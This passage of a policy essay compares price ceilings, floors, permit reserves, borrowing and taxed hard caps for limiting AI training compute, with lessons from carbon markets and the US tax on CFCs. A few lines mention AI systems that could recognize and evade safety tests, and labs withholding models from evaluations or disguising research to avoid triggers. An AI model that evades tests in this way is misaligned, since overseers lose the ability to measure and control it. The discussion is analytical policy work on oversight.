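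If the price ceiling is low enough, the cap hardly matters. *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy* (Jacoby and Ellerman, 2002) gives the example of Denmark, which capped carbon dioxide from its power stations about 30 percent below the level of the mid-1990s. The penalty for exceeding the cap was only about $5 a ton, so companies were likely to pay it. Jacoby and Ellerman call this "a tax with tradable exemptions". A government could do the same with AI by announcing a strict limit on training and selling cheap permits to exceed it.

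### Adding a price floor

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, were among the first to propose such a hybrid, and their main version also had a price floor. A company pays a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond its permits and receives a smaller subsidy for each permit it leaves unused. The permit price cannot rise above the penalty, because companies would pay the penalty instead of buying permits. It also cannot fall below the subsidy, because companies would keep their permits and collect the subsidy instead of selling them.

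To see why this might work better than either a tax or a cap alone, suppose the harm from one more unit of computing is $30 million when the labs use 6 units in total, $40 million when they use 12 and $50 million when they use 18. Ideally, the labs would stop at the total where one more unit does as much harm as it is worth to them. The table compares that total with what they would use under three policies.

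| Change in the value of each unit | Best total | Cap of 12 | Tax of $40 million | Cap of 12, floor of $30 million, ceiling of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $30 million | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rises by $30 million | 18 | 12 | 21 | 18 |

The combination is right in all three cases only because its floor and ceiling match the harm in them. With more possible surprises, it would only approximate the best total. Roberts and Spence showed that, in general, the best hybrid is never worse than the best tax or the best cap, because a government can turn a hybrid into either one by moving the floor and ceiling. But a hybrid with a badly chosen ceiling can do worse than a plain cap.

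The floor matters because a ceiling alone can only raise the quantity above the cap. If the three cases in the table are equally likely, a cap with only a ceiling leads to 14 units on average, while adding the floor brings the average back to 12. Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn point out in *A Symmetric Safety Valve* (2010) that permit prices have collapsed more often than they have spiked. They estimate that a floor in the US sulfur market would have been worth between $1.5 billion and $8.25 billion a year from 1995.

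In their simulations of the electricity industry, a ceiling without a floor also led companies to invest less in clean technology, because it reduced their expected savings. Christoph's proposal for risk-weighted permits has neither a ceiling nor a floor. The equivalent investment under it would be in safeguards, which reduce the number of permits a lab needs. A ceiling would limit the savings from safeguards when permits are expensive, and without a floor those savings could almost vanish when permits are cheap.

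A price floor could be costly if the labs received their permits for free. When the value of each unit falls by $30 million, the government would have to buy back six permits for $180 million, in effect paying the labs not to train. If it auctions the permits instead, it can refuse to sell below $30 million, leaving six permits unsold.

### How much a ceiling is worth

*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997), the working paper for an article published in 2002, estimates the value of adding a price ceiling to a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Pizer ran a model of the world economy and climate under 8,000 combinations of assumptions about growth, costs and damage. The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion, and the best cap only $69 billion. The best hybrid, a cap with a price ceiling, gained about $2 billion more than the tax, which hardly justifies the added complexity.

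The price ceiling was far more valuable when the cap was too strict. Governments at the time wanted to return emissions to their 1990 level, and Pizer tested a cap at that level with ceilings at different prices.

| Ceiling, per ton of carbon | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| $20 | $272 billion gain |
| $50 | $146 billion gain |
| $100 | $287 billion loss |
| $150 | $739 billion loss |
| No ceiling | $3,359 billion loss |

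A $100 ceiling on the permit price removed more than 90 percent of the expected loss, even though there was only about a one-in-four chance that companies would need extra permits at that price in 2010. Most of the loss came from scenarios in which the economy grew quickly and holding emissions at the 1990 level became extremely expensive. Forecasts of what AI training will be worth are at least as uncertain, so an AI cap without a price ceiling could be just as costly a mistake.

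However, Pizer's results depend on an almost flat harm curve. In his model the slope of marginal benefits was −0.0012, compared with 5.4 for marginal costs, because one year's emissions add little to the gases already in the atmosphere. Jacoby and Ellerman note that a threshold would reverse the argument, because selling extra permits could push emissions past it, but they saw no evidence that the climate was near one. Nobody can be very confident that AI is not near such a threshold, since a single large training run might produce a model with a dangerous new ability.

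*A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund, 2009) analyzes the case between these extremes, where each additional unit does somewhat more harm than the last. The best hybrid then has fewer permits than the best plain cap and a price ceiling above the best tax. The government can set a stricter cap because the ceiling limits the worst costs. In Pizer's model, by contrast, the best plain cap for 2010 was so loose that it would have had no effect in about half the scenarios.

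Stranlund finds that both the number of permits and the ceiling should rise as the harm curve gets steeper, so that companies reach the ceiling less often. A government that thinks AI risk grows quickly with scale should therefore treat the ceiling as a rare emergency measure, not as the usual price of training.

### Limiting the extra permits

The regulator can also limit how many permits it sells at the ceiling. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2009) proposed a reserve of permits that the government would auction at a minimum price equal to the ceiling. If companies want fewer permits than the reserve holds, they pay the ceiling price. If they want more, they bid the price above it.

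With a reserve of two permits, the labs in the three-lab example stop at 14 units of computing after the breakthrough, and the price rises to about $63 million. The reserve keeps the price at $50 million only when a smaller surprise raises the value of a unit by between $10 million and about $17 million.

For carbon, Murray and colleagues suggested a reserve of 10 to 20 percent of the annual cap. In this example, a reserve of two permits would be 17 percent of the 12-permit cap, but holding the price at $50 million would take six permits, or half the cap. They recommend choosing the reserve's size by estimating how much companies would emit at the ceiling price under many scenarios and comparing that with the cap. An AI regulator would have trouble making such estimates because it would need to predict breakthroughs.

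A limited reserve may also be easier to get through a legislature. In 1997 seventeen environmental groups wrote to the US president to oppose an unlimited safety valve. By 2008 some of them supported a climate bill with a limited reserve.

### What happened in carbon markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the northeastern United States, has used a reserve of permits since 2014. It had 11 member states in 2026 (Moritz, 2026, *What changes to a regional cap-and-trade program mean for CT*). The original cap was too loose to have any effect, and in January 2013 RGGI announced a 45 percent cut starting in 2014. The price then rose from the floor to the reserve's first trigger of $4 a ton, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In March 2014 power companies bought all 5 million permits in that year's reserve.

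For some years the reserve worked much like an ordinary ceiling. EIA reported that the December 2021 auction ended at that year's trigger price of $13.00. Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* objected that the reserve had added 3.9 million permits to a market that already had too many. Two years later the price again stopped at the trigger, which had risen to $14.88, according to ESAI Power's *RGGI Auction 62 Clears at CCR Trigger of $14.88*.

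The reserve began to run out in 2024. The first auction that year used up the whole year's supply, according to Acadia Center's *RGGI 64th Auction*, so the next one had no extra permits even though the price reached the trigger. In March 2025, RGGI sold all 8.1 million reserve permits, and the price still ended at $19.76, above the $17.03 trigger (RGGI 2025). In September, with none left for the year, RGGI reported a price of $22.25.

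A year later the price was $37.65, and the auction raised more than $1 billion for the first time, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026). The price was more than twice the 2026 trigger of $18.22 (Potomac Economics, *Secondary Market Report*, 2025). RGGI had already decided to enlarge the reserve and give it two trigger prices from 2027, while cutting the cap faster. But Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* reports that some people doubt the program is worth keeping as electricity bills rise. A small reserve protects the cap better than an unlimited ceiling does, but if the price keeps rising, voters may turn against the program.

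RGGI has had trouble with low prices too. Its price floor was only $2.62 in 2025, far below the trigger. *Expanding the Toolkit* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2017) examined a plan to withhold a set number of permits whenever the price fell below an intermediate level. RGGI now has a rule of this kind, described in Mondaq's *RGGI in the American Carbon Credit Trade*.

California uses a firmer floor and ceiling. Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016) write that the number of permits "must adjust" to keep the price in that range. The auction floor began at $10 a ton in 2012 and rises each year by 5 percent plus inflation. In May 2016 companies bought only about 11 percent of the current permits on offer, and the rest stayed off the market because the state would not sell them below the floor. Since 2021 the state has also had a ceiling, initially $65, at which it must sell as many permits as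 companies need.

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) used information available before California's permit market opened to estimate where its price would settle. They found that uncertainty about future emissions was much larger than any reduction an acceptable permit price could bring about, so the price was very likely to settle at the floor or the ceiling.

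This would probably happen with AI too. In the three-lab market, the permit price changes by the same amount as the value of a unit. With a floor of $30 million and a ceiling of $50 million, the price would stay between them only if the value of a unit changed by less than $10 million. The government should choose both limits as carefully as it would choose a tax, since labs will probably pay one of them in most years.

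New Zealand let emitters pay a fixed NZ$25 a ton instead of handing in a permit. Once the market price reached that level, many companies paid the fee for their current emissions and saved their permits for later. The government raised the fee to NZ$35 for 2020 emissions, then replaced it with a reserve of extra permits to be sold if the auction price reached a trigger, which was NZ$50 in 2021. In September 2021 a single auction used up the year's entire reserve of 7 million permits, and the price still ended at NZ$53.85.

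### Breakthroughs that also increase the danger

In the three-lab example so far, the breakthrough has not changed the harm from each unit. If it also makes models more dangerous, a price ceiling has the same weakness as a tax, because the regulator would start selling extra permits just when limiting training mattered most.

The economist Robert Stavins analyzed this kind of connection, which favors a cap over a tax, in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996). Pizer found a mild version in his model, where fast economic growth made emission cuts both more expensive and more valuable. He thinks this helps explain why the tax's advantage over the cap fell from about eight to one in a single year to five to one over the long run. Jacoby and Ellerman doubted that the connection would be significant for one country's climate policy, because a country's costs depend on its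 own economy while the damage depends on global emissions. The connection is more direct for AI, because a training method that makes models better at writing software may also make them better at breaking into computers.

The six extra units the labs buy after the breakthrough are worth $360 million to them. If the harm curve has not moved, these units do $270 million of harm, so selling the permits yields a net gain of $90 million. The next table shows how this gain changes if the breakthrough also adds to the harm from every unit. It compares an unlimited ceiling with a reserve of two permits, both measured against keeping the cap at 12.

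| Added harm per unit | Unlimited ceiling at $50 million | Reserve of two permits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90 million gain | $50 million gain |
| $15 million | 0 | $20 million gain |
| $30 million | $90 million loss | $10 million loss |
| $60 million | $270 million loss | $70 million loss |

The unlimited ceiling is worth having only if harm rises by less than half as much as value. If both rise by $30 million, 12 units is still the best total and the regulator should not sell any more. If harm instead rises by $60 million, the best total falls to six and the regulator should take permits back. The reserve gives up some of the possible gain but avoids most of the possible loss, so it is the better choice for a government that cannot tell which case it faces.

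Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives another reason for caution. He considers a regulator that knows the average harm per unit but not whether the people most eager to consume also do the most harm. Even if the regulator can set any schedule of prices, a plain limit on how much each person may consume has the best worst-case result. If the regulator knows how eagerness and harm are related, a uniform tax can be better. An AI regulator that can't tell whether the labs most eager to train are also the most dangerous is in a similar position. But Kang judges policies only by their worst case, however unlikely, and his limit applies to each user, not to the market total.

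The best argument for a ceiling is that a strict cap might be repealed without one. Pizer thought it unlikely that countries would keep to a somewhat arbitrary target if it proved exceptionally expensive. If the permit price rose to $70 million and the legislature repealed the cap in response, the three labs would use 33 units, compared with 18 under the ceiling. If the chance of repeal without a ceiling is more than about 29 percent, the ceiling leads to less computing on average. A government that doubts its successors would keep a strict cap might accept the ceiling for this reason, even if it expects breakthroughs to be dangerous.

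The regulator could reduce the danger by selling the extra permits in small batches, each at a higher price than the last, or by selling them only to labs whose new models had passed a fresh evaluation. The evaluation would delay the extra permits, and labs would push for it to be quick, as drugmakers push for fast reviews. But it would let the regulator find out what the breakthrough had done before selling permits to use more of it.

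### Buying ahead

A ceiling can also weaken future caps. Suppose the labs learn that each unit will be worth $30 million more next year, and that the regulator will stop selling extra permits then. If this year's permits can still be used next year, the labs will start buying now. Ignoring interest, this year's price rises to $50 million, and the labs use nine units, save three permits and buy three more from the regulator. Those six permits let them train with 18 units next year under a cap of 12.

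As a remedy, one US Senate climate bill would have made only the extra permits expire at the end of the year. Murray and colleagues explain that this fails because companies can use the extra permits first and save their ordinary ones. In the example, the labs would hand in the three extra permits this year, along with six ordinary ones, and save the other six ordinary ones. The bill would also have limited sales at the ceiling price to one month a year, when companies were settling their annual accounts. This does not suit AI training well, because a lab should have to hold its permits before it starts a run.

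Companies react to future caps years in advance. In the US sulfur market, permit prices began climbing in 2004, during the debate over a stricter cap that was to start in 2010. By 2008 they had settled at about double their earlier level.

If companies expect carbon permits to become scarce, they cut pollution early and save permits. Murray and colleagues regard this as an advantage over a tax, which gives companies no comparable way to prepare. But saved AI permits would shift training into later, more dangerous years, so it is safer to let all permits expire, both ordinary and extra. Labs might still bring some training forward to avoid a large increase in the ceiling price. The regulator could discourage this by announcing a schedule of small annual increases, like the 7 percent annual rise in RGGI's trigger price.

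### Borrowing permits

Instead of selling extra permits, a regulator can let a lab borrow from next year's permits, which leaves it fewer next year. The penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, worked this way. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 tons in the next period for each excess ton.

Borrowing permits works well when the high price is temporary, as when a cold winter increases the demand for electricity, but an AI breakthrough is usually permanent. If the three labs borrowed six permits after their breakthrough and owed 7.8 the next year, they would have only 4.2 left. The price would reach $99 million, too high for Lab C to train at all. The labs would probably ask the government to forgive the debt, and the government would find it hard to refuse if refusing meant stopping most training for a year.

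An AI regulator should limit borrowing to a small share of a lab's permits, perhaps 5 percent, and require the lab to repay before it can borrow again. It could also ask for a cash deposit equal to the ceiling price of the borrowed permits, so that the lab still pays for what it used if it goes bankrupt or persuades the government to cancel its debt.

### Lobbying over the ceiling

Pizer argues that selling unlimited permits at a ceiling price would prevent one kind of manipulation. Under a plain cap, companies can make emissions cuts look more expensive than they are, for instance by delaying research into cleaner methods, in the hope that governments will issue more permits. With the ceiling, they can already buy as many permits as they want at a known price, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

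If the price ceiling were lowered from $50 million to $40 million after the breakthrough, the labs would gain about $75 million a year if their first 12 permits were free, and about $195 million if they paid for all of them. Computing would rise from 18 units to 21. The labs might find it easier to ask for a lower ceiling than for a looser cap, because the official cap would still be 12.

Jacoby and Ellerman expected companies to fear that the government would quickly raise a low ceiling to meet a strict cap, and environmental groups to object that countries never met the cap. They thought governments would be more likely to abandon the ceiling if it stayed far below the price needed to meet the cap. For AI, the legislature could put the ceiling and its annual increase in the law and delay any reduction by two or three years, so that labs could not get quick relief by lobbying during a price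 spike. The law could also reduce the next year's cap by the number of extra permits sold, though after a permanent breakthrough this would increase demand for extra permits again.

If several countries accept each other's permits, the lowest ceiling applies to everyone. Suppose the United States sets its ceiling at $50 million and an ally sets one at $30 million. Labs would buy from the ally, and after the breakthrough the three labs in the example would use 24 units instead of 18. Banning the ally from exporting its extra permits would not help much, because its own labs could use those permits at home and sell their ordinary ones abroad. The countries could agree on a common ceiling, but Jacoby and Ellerman thought this would be no easier to negotiate than a common tax.

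## A hard cap with a tax beneath it

A hard cap with a tax beneath it taxes computing below the cap and forbids developers to exceed the cap at any price. A price ceiling, by contrast, lets them exceed it by paying. Felipe Calero, who blogs as felipecalerof, published a detailed design for a taxed hard cap in June 2026. He is not sure that governments will ever need to slow AI down, but he wants them to have a good method ready if they do.

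His design has four parts:

- A hard cap limits the R&D compute that each company may use in a year.
- A tax on R&D compute below the cap rises with the amount a company uses. It starts only past a threshold, so small developers pay nothing.
- A second cap limits the computing in any single training run.
- A separate tax on running models for customers rises with the capability of the model, to slow job losses.

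Calero matches each instrument to a kind of harm. He prefers a cap for harms that could arrive suddenly, for instance if a company lost control of a model or a criminal used one to cause a catastrophe, because a tax set slightly too low would let developers cross the dangerous level. Other harms grow more smoothly as AI advances faster than society can adapt, and for these he prefers a tax, which lets the most valuable work continue. This fits Weitzman's rule if the harm curve is gentle at first and steep later. Nobody knows where the steep part begins, so Calero would limit how fast capabilities grow to give evaluators time to catch a dangerous ability when it appears.

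The cap on single runs stops a company from spending its whole yearly allowance on one model. By one estimate for one laboratory, final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute. At that ratio, a company with a yearly cap of 4×10^26 FLOP would normally put about 4×10^25 into its final run. Without the cap on single runs, it could stop experimenting and train one model with ten times as much. The cap also makes cheating harder, because a huge training run is harder to disguise as computing for customers than small experiments are.

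A company could earn a higher R&D cap with a safety case, a structured argument that it can handle faster progress safely. Calero hopes this would make safety research worth paying for.

He is less confident about the tax on customer use. He assumes that weaker models mostly help workers while stronger ones tend to replace them, so a flat tax on all use would discourage helpful tools too. If job losses turned out to depend on the amount of AI use and not on capability, he would switch to a flat tax. If there were no job losses, he would not tax use at all. Capability is also difficult to measure, and companies could avoid a high tax by running freely downloadable models on their own computers.

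### Why a short pause may not buy useful time

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Calero thinks such a pause gives researchers extra time when it is least useful. He argues that preparation works best in a "critical window" when models are close to gaining a dangerous ability, because researchers can then experiment on systems much like the ones they fear and use capable AI to help.

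During a pause, engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, but developers cannot use the gains in their largest runs. When the pause ends, developers can use all the gains at once. Calero calls this stored-up progress an overhang.

Suppose capability doubles every six months on some scale, and the critical window lasts for two doublings, or 12 months. A six-month pause that ends just before the window opens delays the window without lengthening it. If the stored-up gains then make capability double every four months, the window lasts only eight months. Developers reach the dangerous ability two months later than they would have without a pause, but everyone else has four fewer months in the window to prepare. If the government instead halves the pace of progress throughout the window, it lasts 24 months.

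This argument assumes that people can do little of value before the window opens. But a government could use a six-month pause to hire examiners and write audit rules, both of which would still be useful later. Calero accepts that a pause could be better if danger came without warning, or if preparation took so long that only a complete stop would allow enough time. He also thinks the overhang might grow more slowly in a long slowdown, because chipmakers with fewer orders would improve their chips more slowly.

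A slowdown also creates an overhang. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it and those that break the rules gain more. Calero therefore wants limits that regulators can adjust, such as a cap that rises slowly and a tax with a variable rate. The tax relieves some of the pressure by itself, because companies will pay to use more computing as it becomes more valuable. For the same reason, a fixed tax slows them less each year.

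### What the tax does under a tradable cap

In the three-lab market, a cap of 12 units gives a permit price of $40 million. Adding a tax of $25 million per unit lowers the permit price to $15 million, because the labs will still use all 12 units if the tax and the permit together cost $40 million. Labs A, B and C use 6, 4 and 2 units, as before.

If the labs received their permits for free, the tax moves $300 million a year from them to the government. If the government auctions the permits, the tax adds no revenue, because it reduces what the auction raises by the same $300 million, from $480 million to $180 million.

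A tax of $50 million is more than the twelfth unit is worth. The labs then use only

**(100 − 50)/10 + (80 − 50)/10 + (60 − 50)/10 = 9**

units. Three permits are left over, so the permit price is zero and the cap has no effect.

The tax therefore works like a price floor. Suppose the government caps use at 12 units and taxes each one at $30 million. If every unit becomes worth $30 million less to each lab, the labs cut back to 6 units, but if it becomes worth $30 million more, the cap holds them at 12. A cap with a tax is better than a price ceiling when the government is confident that a breakthrough will add at least as much harm as value, because a price ceiling would let the labs use more units after the breakthrough.

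A tax that rises with each lab's use can also change who gets the permits. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises by $5 million with each unit a lab uses. The permit price settles at $20 million, and Labs A, B and C use about 5.3, 4 and 2.7 units. The total is still 12, but two-thirds of a unit has moved from Lab A to Lab C.

### Caps that companies cannot trade

Calero gives each company its own cap and does not rely on trading. Suppose each of the three labs may use four units and cannot sell any. Each would use all four. The last unit is worth $60 million to Lab A, $40 million to Lab B and $20 million to Lab C, and there is no permit price that could fall to offset a tax.

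The table compares this arrangement with a tradable cap. In the last row, the first two units are free of tax, the third costs $25 million and the fourth costs $65 million.

| Policy | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable cap of 12, no tax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Tradable cap of 12, tax of $25 million | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Tradable cap of 12, tax of $50 million | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
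| Cap of 4 each, no tax | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Cap of 4 each, tax of $25 million | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Cap of 4 each, tax of $50 million | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Cap of 4 each, rising tax | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 9.5 |

Under company caps, a flat tax slows the smallest lab first. At the $50 million rate, Lab A pays $200 million a year without using any less compute. If the government is mainly worried about the leader, it needs the rising tax that Calero proposes, with a top rate above what the last permitted unit is worth to the leader.

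Without a tax, company caps have the opposite bias, because they hold back the leader most and let the others catch up. Calero acknowledges that this could make some risks worse. He also notes that companies learn from one another's research, so the government might need a cap on the whole industry as well.

A high tax also weakens the reward for a good safety case. Raising Lab A's cap from four units to five is worth $55 million a year to the lab with no tax, $30 million with a tax of $25 million, and $5 million with a tax of $50 million. The government could fix this by taxing the extra unit at a lower rate.

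### The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

The United States has used a tax and a cap together before, on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules for tradable allowances in August 1988, and Congress added an excise tax in 1989, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*.

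The agency distributed the allowances to producers and importers according to their 1986 market shares. It needed four employees to run the system, and had expected that regulating every use of the chemicals would take 33, according to Anderson (2017), in *Economic Savings from Using Economic Incentives for Environmental Pollution Control*.

The tax on each pound was a base rate multiplied by a factor for how much damage the chemical did to ozone. CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, had a factor of 1, and halon-1301, used to put out fires, had a factor of 10. These factors resemble the risk weights that Christoph proposes for AI, except that scientists could measure them. The base rate rose quickly:

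| Year | Base rate per pound |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 |
| 1992 | $1.67 |
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |
| Each later year | 45 cents more |

The tax was large relative to the product's market price, which Anderson puts at well over $1 a pound. It raised $360 million in 1990 and more than $1 billion in 1994, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

Experts disagree about whether the tax reduced the use of these chemicals. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* describes two views. In one, the tax made the chemicals so expensive that companies used less than the treaty allowed. In the other, the shrinking allowances would have raised prices anyway, and the tax worked as a windfall profits tax that took the extra profit from producers. The same two outcomes occur in the three-lab market, where a $50 million tax reduces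 computing and a $25 million tax only transfers money to the government.

The timing suggests that the tax caused much of the early drop in US consumption, which fell from 318,000 metric tons in 1989 to 200,000 in 1990, the tax's first year. The treaty then required only a freeze at 1986 levels, which can hardly explain a drop of more than a third in one year. Hoerner credits the tax with helping to cut production well beyond what the treaty required. But companies also knew that a complete phaseout was coming, and the government was helping them find substitutes. Anderson concludes that the tax's effect is difficult to isolate.

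By the end, the cap must have been what limited production. The government banned nearly all new production from January 1996, and paying a tax, however high, would not have exempted a producer. An AI tax might work the same way, reducing computing while the cap was loose and mainly raising money once it was tight.

Producers of CFCs also expected to develop substitutes within a few years. For training compute, the nearest substitute is a better algorithm that gets the same result from fewer operations. The EPA's *The Cost Effectiveness and Environmental Effects of Incentive Systems* (2001) concludes that taxes on emissions encourage more innovation than permits or ordinary regulation. That is welcome when the innovation is a refrigerator without CFCs, but an AI developer that responds to a tax by developing a more efficient algorithm can build a more powerful model without exceeding its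 cap. This is a good reason to limit experiments as well as final training runs.

### Rushing to beat a tax increase

If companies know a tax will rise in January, they have a reason to buy in December. Congress dealt with this by taxing the chemicals that companies other than producers and importers held in stock on January 1. The rate was the difference between the new tax and the old one, or $1.68 a pound for most CFCs in 1993, so companies saved no tax by stocking up.

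Just over 1,000 businesses reported this tax in 1993, owing $47.8 million in total. About $33.7 million of that was on CFC-12, used in car air conditioners, which implies stocks of about 20 million pounds. Companies still had a reason to store CFC-12, since production would soon end and about 90 million older vehicles would still need it in 1995. The Clinton White House's *Stratospheric Ozone* says that the Environmental Protection Agency encouraged them to do so. The stock tax kept companies from saving tax by hoarding, but it was not meant to discourage them from preparing for shortages.

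AI developers cannot store unused computing operations, but they can use them early and keep the results. If the tax rose from $25 million to $50 million per unit on January 1, a lab would save $25 million by moving one unit of training to December. The law could charge the difference on computing already used for any unfinished run or unreleased model, but it could not tax what researchers had learned from their experiments.

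The cap limits the rush because, with a tax of $25 million, Labs A and B already use their full four units, and Lab C has room for only half a unit more. The cap would have to apply to a rolling twelve-month total, or a lab with enough chips could use two years' limits back to back.

A high tax also encourages smuggling. CFCs were cheaper in countries with no tax and slower phaseouts, and Milne (2011), in *The Long View*, cites a case in which prosecutors accused four people of evading millions of dollars in tax. Congress had protected honest producers by taxing imported products that contained the chemicals or were made with them. The tax authorities published a table of the amounts usually used for each product, and an importer could pay less tax by showing that its supplier used less. For AI, a regulator could publish an estimate of the computing used to train each foreign model and let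 the developer prove a lower figure.

### Moving work between affiliates

A rising tax gives a company a reason to split itself up. Lab A uses 3.5 units and owes $57.5 million under the schedule in the table. If it moved half of this work to an affiliate, each company would use 1.75 units and neither would owe anything. Each would also have its own cap, so together they could use eight units.

Calero recognizes the problem and says the regulator would have to add up the computing of related companies. This is easy for subsidiaries but harder for research contracts and minority investments. He would count any computing that a company controls and whose results help its R&D, which would cover a contractor that follows Lab A's instructions. But a startup might do two units of research on its own account, pay no tax, and then sell the results to Lab A. One remedy would be to add the startup's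 computing over the previous year to Lab A's total when Lab A buys the company or its research.

A flat tax with tradable permits avoids most of this trouble, because a unit of compute costs the same whichever company uses it. But it would either tax small developers too or exempt a certain amount for every company, and an exemption would again give companies a reason to divide.

Legislators should also tax each additional unit of compute instead of charging a fixed fee for each bracket. EPA found that some states charged every water polluter in a broad class the same fee, so a polluter had no reason to reduce its discharge unless it could reach a lower class.

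### Adjustment rules and lobbying

Because the ozone tax rose automatically by 45 cents a year, its base rate reached $11.65 a pound by 2009 without another vote in Congress. Milne contrasts this with the Gas Guzzler Tax, whose fuel-economy thresholds had not changed since 1978 and whose rates had not changed since 1990. That tax also exempted sport utility vehicles, because Congress had defined passenger cars before many people drove SUVs every day. Automatic increases would have kept the rates up to date but would not have ended that exemption.

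Automatic rules also cannot respond to facts their authors did not expect. In 1992, after new evidence of damage to the ozone layer, President George H. W. Bush announced a faster phaseout. Congress then had to pass a new law to double the tax for 1993.

For AI, even the expected changes are large. With algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year, a government that wanted to allow growth of only 50 percent a year would have to cut a cap fixed in FLOP by about 40 percent a year. A limit on R&D should slow this improvement, so the regulator would need to measure the rate regularly and update the formula with it.

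Calero suggests two kinds of automatic rule. The government could publish a path for the cap and tax in advance, which would apply unless officials overrode it. Or it could set triggers that tighten the limits once some measure crosses a threshold. For catastrophic risk, he would use tests of models' dangerous abilities and alignment. For job losses, he would use unemployment figures along with earlier signs of automation. To detect AI rapidly speeding up its own development, he would combine several measures, including how much AI raises researchers' productivity and how much of a company's computing goes to AI systems doing research.

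Companies would have a strong reason to keep a trigger from operating. Suppose a trigger raised the tax in the three-lab example from $25 million to $50 million, with caps of four units each. The change would cost the labs about $250 million a year in taxes and lost computing, so each year of delay would save them about that much. They might argue that job losses had another cause, report research as customer service, or withhold their best model from a test.

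An automatic rule takes the decision away from officials whom the labs could lobby at the last minute. Labs can still lobby over the threshold when legislators write the rule, and over the definitions afterward. They also have a reason to manipulate the measurements. The regulator should therefore run the important tests itself, and the limits should tighten gradually as the results worsen, so that labs do not bunch just below a single threshold. Under the rule, a company that failed to supply the data could be presumed to have crossed the threshold.

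False alarms are the main drawback of acting automatically. A faulty test could halve a company's permitted computing before anyone had checked the result. Officials need the power to correct such a mistake, but labs would then lobby them to use it. The law could let officials suspend a trigger for, say, 60 days if they published their reasons, and require a legislative vote for any longer suspension.

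## What a higher price of compute does to an AI race

In most of the three-lab examples so far, a lab compared the price of its next unit of computing with what that unit would earn, and ignored the other labs. A lab in a race has to consider what its rivals are doing, and when computing gets expensive it can cut its spending on safety work instead of on training. A higher price could therefore slow the race without making it safer.

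### Safety and performance from the same chips

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that all pay the same price for computing. Each divides what it buys between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A developer that spends X_p units on performance and X_s units on safety gets performance p and safety s:

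**p = B × X_p^β**

**s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)**

A and B are constants for how productive the developer is. The exponents have these meanings:

- α is the percentage gain in safety from spending 1 percent more computing on safety.
- β is the percentage gain in performance from spending 1 percent more computing on performance.
- θ is the percentage loss of safety when performance rises by 1 percent. If θ is high, stronger systems are much harder to make safe.

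In the model, a developer's safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

Suppose a higher price leads a developer to multiply both kinds of spending by c, a number below 1. Its performance changes by a factor of c^β, and its safety by a factor of

**c^α × (c^β)^(−θ) = c^(α − θβ)**

Since c is below 1, safety improves only if the exponent is negative, that is, if **θ > α/β**. Otherwise the developer loses more from cutting its safety work than it gains from building a weaker system.

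If α and β are both 0.5, θ must exceed 1. The table shows two developers that each start with odds of 4 to 1 and cut their compute to a quarter, which halves their performance.

| θ | New odds for each developer | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 to 1 | falls from 64 to 55 percent |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | stays at 64 percent |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | rises from 64 to 79 percent |

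Developers may also change how they divide their computing, so this argument explains the threshold without proving it. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's plan until no developer wanted to change its own. They then checked that the threshold held for many values of the constants.

The paper does not spell this out, but its equations imply that at the threshold itself, a 50 percent tax would cut each developer's computing by a third, as in the earlier tax examples, and leave the risk of disaster unchanged. With α and β at 0.5, performance would be about 18 percent lower.

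Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper computing might help in cases like one reported in 2022, where language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. But a chatbot's behavior is weak evidence about systems that can do AI research. If such systems can also recognize and evade safety tests, θ could be well above 1, which would strengthen the case for a tax.

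### Charging some labs more than others

Several hybrids would charge labs different prices. Jensen and colleagues studied subsidies for one developer, which also change the gap between rivals, but they did not study taxes that differ between labs.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend its cheap computing on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by encouraging that developer to race harder. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize not growing with performance.

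When one developer is better at turning computing into performance and θ is high, subsidizing the weaker developer is worse for safety than subsidizing the stronger one, because both are more tempted to cut corners in a close race. This suggests that a tax that rises with use, like Calero's, could lose some of its safety benefit by narrowing the leader's advantage. The inference is uncertain because a tax on the leader raises the average price of computing, while a subsidy lowers it.

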